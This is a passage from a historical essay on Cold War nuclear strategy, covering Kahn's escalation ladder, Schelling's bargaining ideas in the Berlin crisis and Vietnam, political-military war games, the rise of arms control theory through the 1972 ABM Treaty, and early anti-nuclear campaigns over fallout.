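| 39–44 | Civilian central wars | 44: "spasm" war, with everything fired at once | None |

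Like Schelling's rivers and borders, the thresholds were lines conspicuous enough for both sides to stop at. At the second threshold, people start to believe that a nuclear war could really happen. The "central sanctuary" is the territory of the two superpowers, which they might avoid attacking even while using nuclear weapons elsewhere. Kahn put "barely nuclear war" at rung 15, below the threshold of nuclear use, because both governments might choose to treat a single ambiguous explosion as an accident. He thought a country could gain by moving to a rung where it was stronger, if the other side was afraid to go higher.

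Kahn offered the ladder as a metaphor and an aid to thinking. He knew that governments could skip rungs or climb down, and that people might disagree about the order. But a neat sequence can make escalation look more controllable than it is. Twenty-four of the 44 rungs lie above the threshold of nuclear use, and no government had ever fought a nuclear war against an enemy who could reply in kind. There was also no evidence that Soviet leaders would divide escalation into the same rungs.

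### A bargaining memo for Kennedy

The problem became urgent in June 1961, when Khrushchev told Kennedy in Vienna that the Soviet Union would sign a treaty with East Germany by the end of the year, ending Western rights in Berlin. Kennedy had asked Dean Acheson, Truman's former secretary of state, to study the problem. *Report by Dean Acheson* called Berlin a conflict of wills and argued that trying to settle it by negotiation before one side had prevailed was "worse than a waste of time and energy". The American Prospect (1994) recounts that Kennedy preferred to negotiate and encouraged an aide, Arthur Schlesinger, to write an unsigned memo criticising Acheson's position.

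Schelling sent Kennedy a paper dated 5 July, "Nuclear Strategy in the Berlin Crisis". *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on his ideas, quotes it at length. Schelling doubted that Soviet leaders would believe an early threat of all-out war. He also saw little point in trying to win a nuclear battle in Germany, because it would either pause or escalate into general war. He proposed using a few nuclear weapons to frighten Soviet leaders into settling. He described this as a war "of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining", in which the damage a bomb did mattered less than what it showed about how far the Americans would go.

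In practice, according to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the defence official Paul Nitze, this meant sending a small force down the autobahn towards Berlin. If Soviet forces resisted, the United States would begin selective nuclear strikes, accompanied by messages and visible restraint. The first strike might be a demonstration on Soviet soil. Schelling had written about rocking a boat to make the other passenger row, and his proposal applied the same idea to nuclear weapons. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, noted that the paper made a "deep impression" on Kennedy, who read it over the weekend of 21 July.

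Nitze, then an assistant secretary of defense, thought limited nuclear strikes were "a mug's game". If the Americans used three weapons, the Russians might use six, and the Americans would then use twelve. At that rate the ninth strike would use 768 weapons, but Nitze expected one side to decide before then that it was better to use its whole force first. Ellsberg's threshold explains why. Each exchange makes holding back less attractive and raises the chance that the other side is about to launch everything, and both changes favour striking first.

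Kennedy and his advisers took up the argument in the Cabinet Room late on 10 October 1961. Nitze had drafted a sequence of responses to a blockade of Berlin, called "Poodle Blanket". Its last stage had three parts: selective nuclear strikes to show resolve, limited strikes for military advantage, and general nuclear war. Kennedy asked whether the first two were likely to happen without the third. Nitze said that the first two would tempt the Soviet Union to strike first, so the United States should consider striking first itself, and could "in some real sense be victorious". McNamara disagreed. On 23 October Kennedy approved the sequence with selective strikes still in it.

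On the same day the intelligence agencies finished the CIA's *Probable Soviet and Other Reactions to Certain US Military Measures* (1961), which examined five ways of using nuclear weapons once fighting over Berlin had begun. The paper judged that if the United States set off a test explosion, Soviet leaders might conclude that it was bluffing. If it hit one isolated site in the Soviet Union, they might mistake the strike for the start of a general attack and launch everything. If they did not, they would most likely hit an isolated American or NATO site in return while trying to start negotiations. American strikes on Soviet troops or airfields in East Germany would probably bring nuclear retaliation.

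In the fifth hypothetical case, the United States destroyed about a hundred bomber and missile bases aimed at Western Europe, spared the cities, and announced that it had done so. The estimators were virtually certain that the Soviet Union would respond with all its forces and that the announcement would have no effect. Their judgment cast doubt on the "no cities" policy, which McNamara made public eight months later.

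The estimate gave some support to both Schelling and Nitze. The estimators thought a single strike would probably make Soviet leaders see a greater risk and want to talk, as Schelling hoped, but that they would retaliate before talking to avoid looking intimidated. The estimators also thought that once a nuclear exchange began, the rules for access to Berlin would soon matter less than national survival, leaving little to bargain about. This was informed guesswork by agencies that a month earlier had cut their count of Soviet missiles to a fraction of the old figure. The head of Air Force intelligence dissented in a footnote, arguing that strikes with more military value would have impressed the Russians more.

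The crisis ended without a test of either view. East Germany closed the border on 13 August and built the Berlin Wall, and on 17 October Khrushchev dropped his deadline. Ten days later American and Soviet tanks faced each other at a crossing point in the city, then withdrew. Nitze was sure that American nuclear superiority had made Khrushchev back down, but *America's Cold Warrior* points out that this superiority had been much the same when the crisis began in 1958. Raymond Garthoff recalled in Gould's *Living in the Question?* (2003) that some American analysts at the time thought Khrushchev's motive was partly defensive, to steady East Germany. If they were right, the Wall gave him most of what he needed by stopping the flight of East Germans to the West.

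### Playing the crisis

Officials could rehearse such a crisis in a political-military game, in which teams play the governments and a control team decides the consequences of their moves. RAND's social scientists developed the method in the mid-1950s. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), ethical questions rarely came up in RAND's discussions, but players made moral judgments during these games.

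*The Political Exercise* (Bloomfield, 1961) describes a game played at MIT in September 1960. Its designers invented a revolt against a pro-Western government and set it one year in the future. Seven diplomats and scholars played the United States and seven played the Soviet Union, each team with a military adviser. The Soviet team had to behave as the Kremlin probably would, while the American team was free to try something better than current policy.

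The teams never met. In each of four rounds they wrote down their estimate of the situation, their aims and their moves, and passed them to a control team of two umpires and five consultants. The control team worked out the consequences, added events in other countries, and gave both sides a new situation. The military advisers could quickly estimate how a battle would stand after one day or three, so the politics could continue after fighting broke out. At the end, everyone discussed at length what they had been thinking.

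The designers most wanted to study a military confrontation, but both teams kept avoiding one. On the second night the umpires moved the clock forward and told both teams that their positions would crumble unless they at least considered sending troops.

Schelling had developed rules for a game about Iran at MIT in 1960, probably the same one. Over the summer of 1961 he and Alan Ferguson worked out a Berlin version at RAND. Officials played it at Camp David from 8 to 11 September, four weeks after the border closed. According to Arms Control Wonk, the first four games in the series were about Berlin, and the series continued until October 1963. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, was the most senior official to take part.

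In an interview held by WGBH, a participant, probably Schelling, recalled that he had expected the games to reach the brink of nuclear war easily. The organisers of the first one he joined assumed the war would go nuclear very quickly and planned to study what would happen at SAC headquarters, but almost nothing ever happened there. A typical game began with an uprising in East Germany and a Soviet move into Berlin, and each side then tried to leave the next dangerous step to the other. The control team gave the players false information to provoke them, but this rarely worked.

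The games did teach some practical lessons. Speed often mattered more than size, since a platoon that arrived within a day might achieve what would later take a company or more. American, British, French and German players also tested an agreement that fixed in advance what the allies would do at each stage of a crisis. After two and a half days they concluded that its main effect was to make them argue about which stage they had reached instead of what to do next. This was a warning for anyone relying on Kahn's ladder, because even allies who had agreed on the stages could not agree which one they were in.

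*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) uses the records of 26 American games from 1958 to 1972 to examine why players held back from using nuclear weapons. According to *Article Review 120* (Ludvik 2019), players mentioned the danger of retaliation in twelve games, doubts about military usefulness in nine, their country's reputation in eight, and ethics in only three. Ludvik finds about a quarter of these classifications debatable but accepts that senior officials were far more cautious than the Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s.

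This caution was reassuring, but it showed only how Americans behaved, since Americans also played the Soviet side. The interviewee thought the players held back partly because they expected Soviet leaders to be as careful as they were. A game could therefore easily repeat the mirror-imaging that had spoiled the missile forecasts. The players at Camp David also did not have to fear for their families. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, someone remarked that the crisis showed how realistic Schelling's games were, and someone else replied that the games only showed how unrealistic "this Cuban stuff" was.

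### Brodie's dissent

By 1965 many strategists had accepted the "firebreak" theory. They believed that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons was the only dependable barrier to escalation, so NATO should build up its conventional forces and rely on them even in a large war. In *Escalation and the Nuclear Option* Brodie argued that the United States might do better to threaten, or even use, small nuclear weapons on the battlefield. He reasoned that people fear nuclear weapons so much that an enemy would be less likely to respond automatically and more likely to stop. He added that a firebreak works only if the enemy believes in it too.

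Brodie wanted decisions to depend on what the enemy was trying to do. A probe and a determined invasion call for different responses, and he thought officials could usually tell them apart. His main evidence was Soviet behaviour over Berlin and Cuba, where Moscow had backed down when it met resistance.

He was right that his opponents' view of escalation rested on intuition, but his own evidence was thin. No Soviet government had yet faced a nuclear strike, and the estimators of 1961 had expected the Soviets to respond to one with nuclear weapons. He also inferred from the outcome in Cuba that Soviet leaders had never thought they were risking war. *America's Cold Warrior* reports that the stronger action Nitze supported there would have led Soviet forces to use nuclear weapons.

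### Compellence and the bombing of North Vietnam

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling developed his ideas about using force to bargain. Slaughter, in *Introduction to the Veritas Paperback Edition*, picks out the premise that governments had once treated military action as an alternative to bargaining but now had to treat it as part of bargaining. Schelling coined the word "compellence" for using threats or limited harm to make an opponent act. A government can deter by drawing a line and waiting, but to compel, it has to start doing something painful or dangerous, keep it up until the opponent complies, and be believed when it promises to stop. The opponent must also know exactly what will count as compliance, and he has to give way in public.

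In 1964 the Johnson administration wanted North Vietnam to stop supporting the communist insurgents in the South. John McNaughton, a former Harvard law professor and a friend of Schelling's, now held Nitze's old post at the Pentagon. He helped plan a bombing campaign that would start out limited and grow heavier, so that North Vietnam's leaders would expect worse and give in.

The Pentagon tested this strategy in war games before adopting it. According to the Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*, the first Sigma game of 1964 ran from 6 to 9 April, with three teams of about fifteen people from the government, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. A second followed in September. The players in the series included Bundy, General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force and General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In both 1964 games, the communist side answered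 American pressure by sending more men south, and the bombing did not make Hanoi give up. The Hoover Institution credits the games with predicting the dates when the bombing would start and marines would land at Da Nang. The forecast of Hanoi's response was more valuable, because the bombing was already under discussion.

The games made little difference to policy. George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued against bombing in October 1964 on similar grounds and persuaded almost nobody. Bundy had seen the games, yet in February 1965 he recommended a campaign of "sustained reprisal". He put its chance of success between 25 and 75 per cent, and thought it worth trying even if it failed, because it would show that the United States had done what it could. Players who disliked the result of a game could also blame the control team, which used its own judgment rather than fixed rules to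 decide what each move achieved.

The campaign, called Rolling Thunder, began on 2 March 1965. American aircraft first attacked targets in the southern part of North Vietnam and gradually worked north, while Washington held off attacking the most valuable targets near Hanoi and the port of Haiphong. It paused the bombing several times to give Hanoi a chance to respond. In the summer of 1966, a group of scientists reviewing the bombing at the Pentagon's request found that it had no measurable direct effect on Hanoi's ability to support the war. By the time the campaign ended in November 1968, the United States had dropped more than 600,000 tons of bombs on the North. Hanoi was still sending soldiers south, and the American force in South Vietnam had grown from about 23,000 to more than 500,000.

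Several of Schelling's own conditions for compellence were missing. Washington could not easily see whether Hanoi had stopped supporting the insurgents, and Hanoi could resume at any time. The gradual increase was meant as a warning, but it also gave North Vietnam time to disperse its supplies, build air defences and get help from the Soviet Union and China. North Vietnam was mostly agricultural and had few factories to lose. Hanoi was fighting to unite Vietnam, while McNaughton wrote in March 1965 that 70 per cent of the American aim was to avoid a humiliating defeat. The theory could explain the failure afterwards, but it could not be used to predict how much pain Hanoi would accept. LeMay and other generals blamed the gradual approach and wanted to hit much harder at the start, but they had no better way of knowing Hanoi's limit.

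People still disagree about how much of this was Schelling's doing. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* holds that the administration applied Schelling's belief in measured, graduated bombing through his protégé, McNaughton. But Walt Rostow, another adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, had been urging pressure on the North since 1961 for his own reasons. Fred Kaplan's 1983 history, *The Wizards of Armageddon*, reports that when McNaughton came to Schelling for advice in 1964, the two could not think of a concession that Hanoi would make, that Washington could verify, and that Hanoi could not simply reverse once the bombing stopped. Schelling did advise that the bombing last no more than three weeks, because if it hadn't worked by then it never would.

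According to Kaplan, Schelling had good reason to expect the campaign to fail, and the administration ignored the most useful thing he told it. Schelling did not make his warning public. *Arms and Influence*, published in the campaign's second year, discusses the bombing as an example of coercion. In one passage Schelling considers a similar campaign against China and writes that nuclear weapons "are sure to be considered". *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* takes this to mean he thought such a campaign might be needed, but the words only predict what officials would discuss. Schelling broke openly with the government over the war in May 1970, when he and other Harvard professors went to Washington to protest to Kissinger about the invasion of Cambodia.

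## The making of arms control theory, 1958 to 1972

The defence intellectuals who worked out how to cooperate with the Soviet Union were often the same people who worked out how to threaten it. They used "arms control" to mean military cooperation between rivals to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for, whether or not it reduced the number of weapons. Between late 1958 and early 1961 a few dozen people turned this idea into a field with its own seminars and textbooks, and with friends in the White House.

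### Geneva, 1958

On 10 November 1958, delegations from five Western and five communist countries met in Geneva for a conference on surprise attack. The two sides disagreed from the start about its purpose. According to Soviet broadcasts that the CIA (1958) collected, William Foster, the chief American delegate, called it a conference of technical experts and left disarmament out of his speech. The Soviet delegates refused to discuss inspection unless the West also discussed limiting forces. The conference ended in December without agreement.

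The Americans had not agreed among themselves either. The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958) had delivered a preparatory report in mid-August. In *Memorandum From Minshull to Killian*, Minshull told James Killian, the president's science adviser, that the group thought the talks had to cover limited arms control. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to base the talks only on the intelligence that inspectors could gather inside the Soviet Union.

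Afterwards Eisenhower's science advisers wrote a memorandum on what had gone wrong, and Killian sent it to the State Department (*Letter From Killian to Herter*). The advisers pointed out that inspectors who watch an enemy's bases may give warning of an attack, but they also learn the location and readiness of his forces. Warning was very useful when armies took weeks to mobilise, but missiles would leave only minutes to act on it. The information about bases would still help an attacker as much as ever. An inspection scheme could therefore make a surprise attack easier, and nobody had worked out which schemes would.

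The advisers thought it was a mistake to rely on a new study group for each conference. They wanted a permanent staff, contracts with organisations such as RAND, and meetings that might last a whole academic summer. The government's next large effort was another single report. According to *Letter From Gates to Herter*, Charles Coolidge wrote it for the State and Defense departments ahead of a ten-nation conference in March 1960.

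### A summer in Cambridge

Academics around Boston had meanwhile been holding their own seminars on disarmament, but they had little to read. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who had been in the delegation at Geneva, wrote in Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960) that this was because people had not done the work. He did not blame secrecy, since military secrets leaked constantly and even the classified literature had little on the subject.

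That special issue was their first attempt to fill the gap. The Johnson Foundation of Racine, Wisconsin, paid for it. On 20 and 21 May 1960, most of the authors debated their drafts with about forty other specialists. The authors included Schelling, Kahn, Kissinger, the physicist Edward Teller, an economist, several lawyers and Senator Hubert Humphrey. The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm argued for unilateral disarmament.

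A summer study in Cambridge followed. Arms Control Wonk's *Endless Summer* (2012) lists among its members Wiesner, Schelling, the physicists Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf, the lawyer Louis Sohn, and Henry Rowen, who had worked on RAND's air base study. In the autumn, Schelling and Morton Halperin, a young political scientist, tested draft chapters of a textbook in a new Harvard-MIT seminar. The two universities and the Ford Foundation supported the work, according to Epicenter's *The Power of Restraint in the “Golden Age” of Arms Control*. Halperin had pestered Schelling to write the textbook because the field had only essays on parts of the problem.

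Several people from the seminar soon had jobs under Kennedy. McGeorge Bundy became national security adviser, with Walt Rostow as his deputy and Carl Kaysen on his staff. Rowen went to the Pentagon and Abram Chayes to the State Department, and Wiesner became the president's science adviser. Schelling recalled that officials had the textbook, *Strategy and Arms Control*, within two weeks of the inauguration. Its ideas reached the government unusually quickly for academic work because the readers had already spent months discussing them.

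Donald Brennan, a mathematician who had edited the *Daedalus* issue, published an enlarged version as a book in early 1961. According to the political scientist Emanuel Adler in *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), the first printing of 20,000 copies sold out, which was unheard of for such a specialised work. In Britain, Hedley Bull, an Australian who taught at the London School of Economics, published *The Control of the Arms Race* the same year. He shared much of the Americans' outlook but gave more weight to the political quarrels that made governments want weapons.

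### Cooperating with an enemy

Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) quotes Schelling and Halperin's three aims for arms control: to avoid a war that neither side wants, to reduce the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the violence if war comes. They wrote that the aims of arms control and military strategy "should be substantially the same."

In 1960 it was new, and did not come naturally, to say that the United States and the Soviet Union had strong reasons to cooperate on weapons, where they seemed most opposed. If each side's vulnerable bombers tempt the other to strike first, each side gains when the other protects its own. Most people could accept that the two countries might cooperate on something. But Jervis recalls in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that people treated disarmament and military policy as separate or even opposed subjects,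 and that anyone who spoke of interests shared with Moscow risked looking soft on communism.

Schelling worked out the consequences in his *Daedalus* essay *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, which the journal reprinted in 2005. He thought the Geneva agenda had moved away from disarmament without anyone fully recognizing it. Diplomats still classed "measures to safeguard against surprise attack" as disarmament, but such measures protect nuclear forces so that they can retaliate. They might require more weapons, or different ones, and could cost more money.

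Advocates of disarmament wanted to abolish the means of war. Schelling replied that people would still know how to make weapons, so an arms race could start again after disarmament. Like Frederick Dunn in 1946, he thought cheating would bring the greatest advantage when nobody else was armed. He also suspected that people were applying a double standard if they thought governments could never live peacefully with weapons but could agree to abolish them and keep that agreement forever.

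Arms control did not need a treaty either. When Schelling wrote, the United States and the Soviet Union had gone more than a year without testing nuclear weapons, though they had signed no agreement. Each apparently held back because it expected the other to resume testing if it did. Their bombers also kept to certain lines on patrol, and neither side jammed the other's military communications. Schelling thought that such unspoken limits had to be simple. Two governments can both recognise a halt to all tests, but if each decides for itself what sizes, heights and places of test to permit, they are unlikely to choose the same ones.

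Some of his proposals were for use in a crisis. He wanted Washington and Moscow to agree in advance who would contact whom after an accident or a false alarm, and to keep some Soviet observers in the United States who could be sent quickly to see that no attack was under way. In the Cuban crisis of 1962, some messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct teletype link, the hotline.

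He also saw a use for exchanging information. Suppose a country feels safe as long as its enemy has no more than twice as many missiles. The Air Force's August 1960 forecast of Soviet missiles in mid-1963 would then require 350 American missiles, and the Army and Navy's forecast only 100. The Soviet Union might therefore save money by proving how few missiles it had, if it could do so without revealing where they were.

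### How much inspection is enough

American policy was to accept no arms limit without inspection, but complete inspection looked impossible. Eisenhower's science advisers estimated that a comprehensive system would need tens of thousands of people. They recommended tailoring inspection to each limit, and making it strictest where it was the only way to detect cheating and where cheating could upset the balance of power before anyone found out. They also suggested inspecting a random sample, as factories do with their products.

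A worked example shows what a sample can do. Suppose a country has 1,000 sites and breaks the rules at 20 of them, and inspectors visit 100 chosen at random. Each illegal site has a 90 per cent chance of escaping a visit, so the chance of missing all 20 is about

$$0.9^{20}\approx 0.12,$$

and the inspectors will catch the country about 88 per cent of the time. If it cheats at only one site, they will catch it 10 per cent of the time. Sampling is therefore good enough for a limit that only large-scale cheating can upset, such as a high ceiling on missiles. It is a poor way to police a total ban, where one hidden site may matter. (The example also assumes that the inspectors know about all 1,000 sites.)

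Schelling acknowledged the weaknesses of this approach. Each measure had to be judged on its strategic effects, which experts would dispute. A satellite, for example, might warn a defender of an attack or help an attacker find targets. By the time two governments had agreed on the details, new technology might have made the agreement harmful. The more narrowly they defined a measure, the more likely it was to favour one side.

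The founders also disagreed about what "stability" meant. Stanford FSI's *Disarmament, Arms Control, and Stability*, which outlines Benjamin Wilson's research on the group, contrasts the strategists' view of it as a static balance between protected forces with the view of Wiesner, a control engineer. Wiesner wanted a comprehensive system of limits that would keep correcting the arms race, as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. The strategists' version won, and it largely did not address the arms race itself.

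Jervis, writing thirty years later, thought early arms control theory also left out politics. He found it hard to name a war that both sides would have called off as soon as it began. Governments mostly fight over territory, power and ideology, and a government that expects its position to collapse may attack even if striking first brings little advantage. Ellsberg's formula accounted for this with a term for the value of continued peace, but arms control could do little to change that value. Protecting forces from attack removes one reason for war, the advantage of striking first, but the early literature rarely compared that reason with the others.

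The new policy also drew a moral objection. In 1970 The Harvard Crimson argued that it served the two superpowers, because it kept others from getting nuclear weapons and left the superpowers free to use conventional force against weaker countries. Bull came close to agreeing in 1976, when he judged that the agreements protected the superpowers' joint interest in "the existing distribution of power" (quoted in Cameron 2020, *What History Can Teach*).

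### The case against defence

The theory implied that a country could make itself less safe by defending its cities, a conclusion most people found perverse. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system uses radar to track incoming missiles and launches interceptors to destroy them. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and a first strike on one side's missiles would leave that side with only 100. If each side also had a defence that could stop 100 missiles, it would stop a tenth of a first strike of 1,000 but all of the retaliation. The defence would therefore help a country that struck first much more than one that was attacked.

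Ellsberg's threshold shows how a defence can affect a crisis. In the earlier example, a country facing a protected force should hold back unless it is 95 per cent sure of an attack. If a defence cuts its loss from striking first from 95 to 30, while its loss from being struck first stays at 100, the threshold drops to 30 per cent. The other side can work this out too, which gives it more reason to strike first.

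The answer changes if the interceptors guard missiles instead of cities. Suppose that 1,000 attacking missiles each have a 90 per cent chance of destroying one silo, which again leaves the victim about 100 missiles if it has no defence. If its interceptors stop 100 of the attacking missiles, 100 silos escape attack and about 90 of the other 900 survive. The victim can then retaliate with about 190 missiles, and about 90 arrive even if the attacker intercepts 100. Defending missiles can therefore restore most of the retaliation that defending cities takes away. But a rival cannot easily tell whether radars and interceptors built for one purpose will later serve the other.

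A rival would probably respond by adding to its offensive forces. If the victim's 100 surviving missiles carry three warheads each, 200 of the 300 warheads get through and the defence fails. But three-warhead missiles are also better for a first strike, since 334 of them can aim a warhead at each of 1,000 silos. The defence would leave both sides with more weapons and more reason to fear an attack.

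McNamara set out much of this argument in a speech in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. He said that the Soviet Union would build more missiles to cancel out a heavy American missile defence, then priced at $40 billion. In the same speech he announced a lighter system, Sentinel, to defend against the few missiles China might have in the 1970s. Congress and the Joint Chiefs had been pressing for a missile defence, and Johnson faced an election in 1968.

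Many officers had never accepted the reasoning. Adler quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who writes that most of the military found such theories "odd" because they seemed to imply that the United States should neither aim at Soviet missiles nor defend its own people.

### Persuading Moscow

Soviet officials also found the argument odd. American scientists had been making it to their Soviet colleagues since early 1964, when Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann gave a paper on missile defence and the arms race at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. The Pugwash conferences had brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War since 1957. Ruina had run the Pentagon agency responsible for advanced missile-defence research, so he could speak with some authority about the limits of missile defence.

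Smaller meetings explored the subject in more depth. The chemist Paul Doty of Harvard chaired a Soviet-American study group funded by the Ford Foundation. His Soviet counterpart was Mikhail Millionshchikov, vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *RG XXI-B*, the group first met in Cambridge in June 1964 for two weeks of off-the-record talks, with missile defence on the agenda. Each side could try out arguments there without committing its government.

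The early results were discouraging. In October 1964 a Soviet general, Nikolai Talensky, argued in a Moscow journal that missile defences were purely defensive and threatened nobody. A month later the Soviet Union paraded Galosh, the interceptor it was preparing to install around Moscow. When President Johnson met Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, McNamara urged Kosygin to limit missile defences. McNamara later recalled that Kosygin turned red, pounded the table and told him that defence was moral and offence immoral.

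American and Soviet scientists met again in Moscow that December. In June 1968 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, announced that his government was ready to discuss limits on both offensive missiles and defences. The invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) until November 1969. By then the two governments had almost reversed their positions. Soviet negotiators wanted a treaty on defences above all, while President Nixon wanted to stop the growth of Soviet offensive forces and was asking Congress for a new ABM system to bargain with.

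This system, Safeguard, used the same components as Sentinel but placed them mainly around American missile silos. The Senate approved the money by a single vote in August 1969, amid the reaction against the Vietnam War and protests by people who lived near proposed sites. Nixon could not count on winning many more such votes. In May 1971 the two governments agreed on a treaty about defences, together with some limits on offensive weapons. Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed both agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972.

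| | ABM Treaty | Interim Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Permanent, though either side could withdraw on six months' notice | Five years |
| Main limit | Two sites each, one near the capital and one near a missile field, with up to 100 interceptors apiece | ICBM launchers frozen at just over 1,050 American and about 1,600 Soviet; submarine launchers capped at up to 710 and 950 |
| Left open | Research, and modernising the permitted sites | The number of warheads on each missile |

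As Eisenhower's advisers had recommended, the two sides used a method of inspection that suited the limits. They relied on satellites rather than admitting inspectors, because missile silos and the huge radars of a nationwide missile defence take years to build and are easy to see from orbit. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

Doty (1991), in *Arms Control*, considered the ABM Treaty the model of the theoretical approach and thought it had met all three aims. It certainly saved money, and if the reasoning about retaliation is right, it also made a first strike less attractive. His claim about limiting the violence of a war is harder to accept, because the treaty deliberately left most people on both sides undefended. It could have limited the violence only indirectly, by removing one reason to build more missiles.

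### Did the experts make the difference?

Adler argues that American experts supplied the theory of arms control, that Washington adopted it as its negotiating position, and that it then spread to Moscow. Leaders had to rely on theories of nuclear war because no two nuclear-armed powers had fought one. Adler calls the experts an epistemic community, a network whose members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy they want adopted.

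Several other explanations fit much of the same evidence. The Soviet Union was far behind in long-range missiles in the early 1960s but had roughly caught up by 1970, so it could agree to a freeze without accepting inferiority. Both countries wanted to spend less. Soviet leaders also believed that American technology was ahead, and Adler himself lists this among their motives. Even a government that still thought defence was moral could want to stop a rival from building a better one. Cameron describes the talks as part of a wider effort by both superpowers to keep control of their allies, contain the German question and calm opposition at home.

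The timing does not show which of these explanations is right. Moscow's position changed between mid-1967 and late 1969, when Soviet scientists heard the American argument again, but the United States also approved its own ABM system in those years and the Soviet missile force grew rapidly. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in his 1999 book *Unarmed Forces*, gives the Soviet scientists a large part in the change. The scientists probably helped by giving Soviet officials a respectable reason to drop a position that no longer served them. It is much harder to show that the officials would have kept that position without the scientists.

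Adler's case is stronger for the United States. In 1967 it had better technology and more missiles than the Soviet Union, so neither parity nor fear of being outclassed explains why McNamara, the secretary of defense, asked the Soviet premier to give up missile defence. McNamara's argument came from American scientists, who later used it against their own government's programme. Kahn complained that about 90 per cent of the scientists who spoke publicly on defence opposed ABM. Cost and the war in Vietnam also influenced senators, but the Senate margin was one vote, so the scientists' testimony may well have mattered.

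But the experts were never united. Brennan, who had edited the field's founding volume, became a prominent supporter of defending cities. Kahn also favoured missile defence, and Wohlstetter testified for Safeguard because it would protect missiles. The experts all accepted that forces should survive an attack, but they drew opposite conclusions about ABM. Adler allows for this by describing the community as several factions with some common ground. That description fits the history but weakens the claim, because the shared theory did not determine the policy.

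The offensive limits are the best evidence against a strong version of his argument. A government guided by the theory would have tried hard to stop missiles with several separately aimed warheads, because they favour a first strike. The Nixon administration kept them. It expected to have about 3,200 such warheads when the Interim Agreement expired in 1977, and continued developing a new bomber, a new submarine missile and a new ICBM. Cameron attributes this to the Pentagon, conservative voters and allies in Europe, who wanted proof that the United States still had an edge. Nixon told his advisers that "to our allies and the public, appearances matter."

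Wilson's explanation in Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025) is less flattering. He argues that the scientists who advised the government represented laboratories and weapons contractors, and always favoured more research on better weapons. That fits the 1972 agreements, which left room for new missiles, but not the campaign against ABM, since ABM was itself a large and well-funded weapons programme. Schelling, at least, complained in a 1985 article that arms control had gone wrong since 1972, because negotiators argued over the number of weapons and neglected accuracy, speed and the number of warheads for each target.

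## Strategists and protest movements, 1945 to 1972

The physicists who testified against missile defence in 1969 had allies in the suburbs of Boston, Chicago and Seattle who knew little about strategic stability but had found out that the Army wanted to put nuclear warheads near their homes. People outside government had been campaigning about the bomb since 1945. Although many strategists thought the campaigners were naive, and many campaigners thought the strategists were callous, both groups contributed to the test ban of 1963 and the ABM Treaty of 1972.

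### The atomic scientists

The first campaigners came from the bomb project. In June 1945 seven scientists at its Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, warned the government that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would start an arms race, and proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. The government bombed Japan without a demonstration. By the end of the year veterans of the project had founded the Federation of American Scientists. *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021) explains that the Federation was meant to prevent a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. Eugene Rabinowitch, one of the seven Chicago scientists, helped start the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that December.

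The scientists lobbied hard against a bill, backed by the War Department, that would have given the armed forces a large say over atomic energy. They won, and Congress created a civilian commission instead through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Their larger aim, international control, failed with the Baruch Plan. The Bulletin survived as a place where scientists could argue about nuclear policy in public. From 1947 its cover carried a clock showing how close the editors thought the world was to catastrophe. They set it at seven minutes to midnight, then moved it to three after the first Soviet test and to two in 1953, after both sides had tested thermonuclear weapons.

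In 1945 the people who ran the campaign also had the secret knowledge. Over the next decade, some of the best-known physicists, such as Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, became government advisers and could discuss much of what they knew only in private. Campaigners outside government needed an issue they could investigate without secret information.

### Fallout

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Bravo at Bikini, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15. Fallout, the radioactive debris that drops from the cloud, reached inhabited atolls, and the Navy evacuated 236 islanders. Fallout also landed on a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, more than 80 miles away. All 23 of the crew developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator died that September. Within about a year some 30 million Japanese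 had signed petitions against nuclear weapons.

Fallout harmed people in peacetime, and civilian scientists could measure it. Strontium-90, one of its ingredients, behaves in the body much like calcium. It falls on grass, passes through cows into milk, and lodges in children's bones. Half of it decays in about 29 years. In 1958 scientists and other residents of St Louis began collecting baby teeth, which hold a record of the strontium a child took in around birth. Their first results, published in *Science* in 1961, showed that strontium-90 levels had risen steadily in children born in the early 1950s.

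Experts disagreed about how much this mattered. Edward Teller, the physicist most closely associated with the hydrogen bomb, stressed how small the risk was for any one person. The chemist Linus Pauling multiplied the risk by the world's population. If fallout gave each person a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal cancer, to use an invented figure, nobody would notice the risk in his own life, but 30,000 of the world's three billion people would die. Both men could be right about the arithmetic and still disagree about testing. They also disagreed about whether very small doses did proportionate harm, which nobody could yet settle. In January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists.

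Three organisations turned this worry into campaigns.

| Organisation | Began | What it demanded | How it campaigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) | United States, 1957 | An agreed end to all nuclear tests, as a first step towards disarmament | Newspaper advertisements and local committees |
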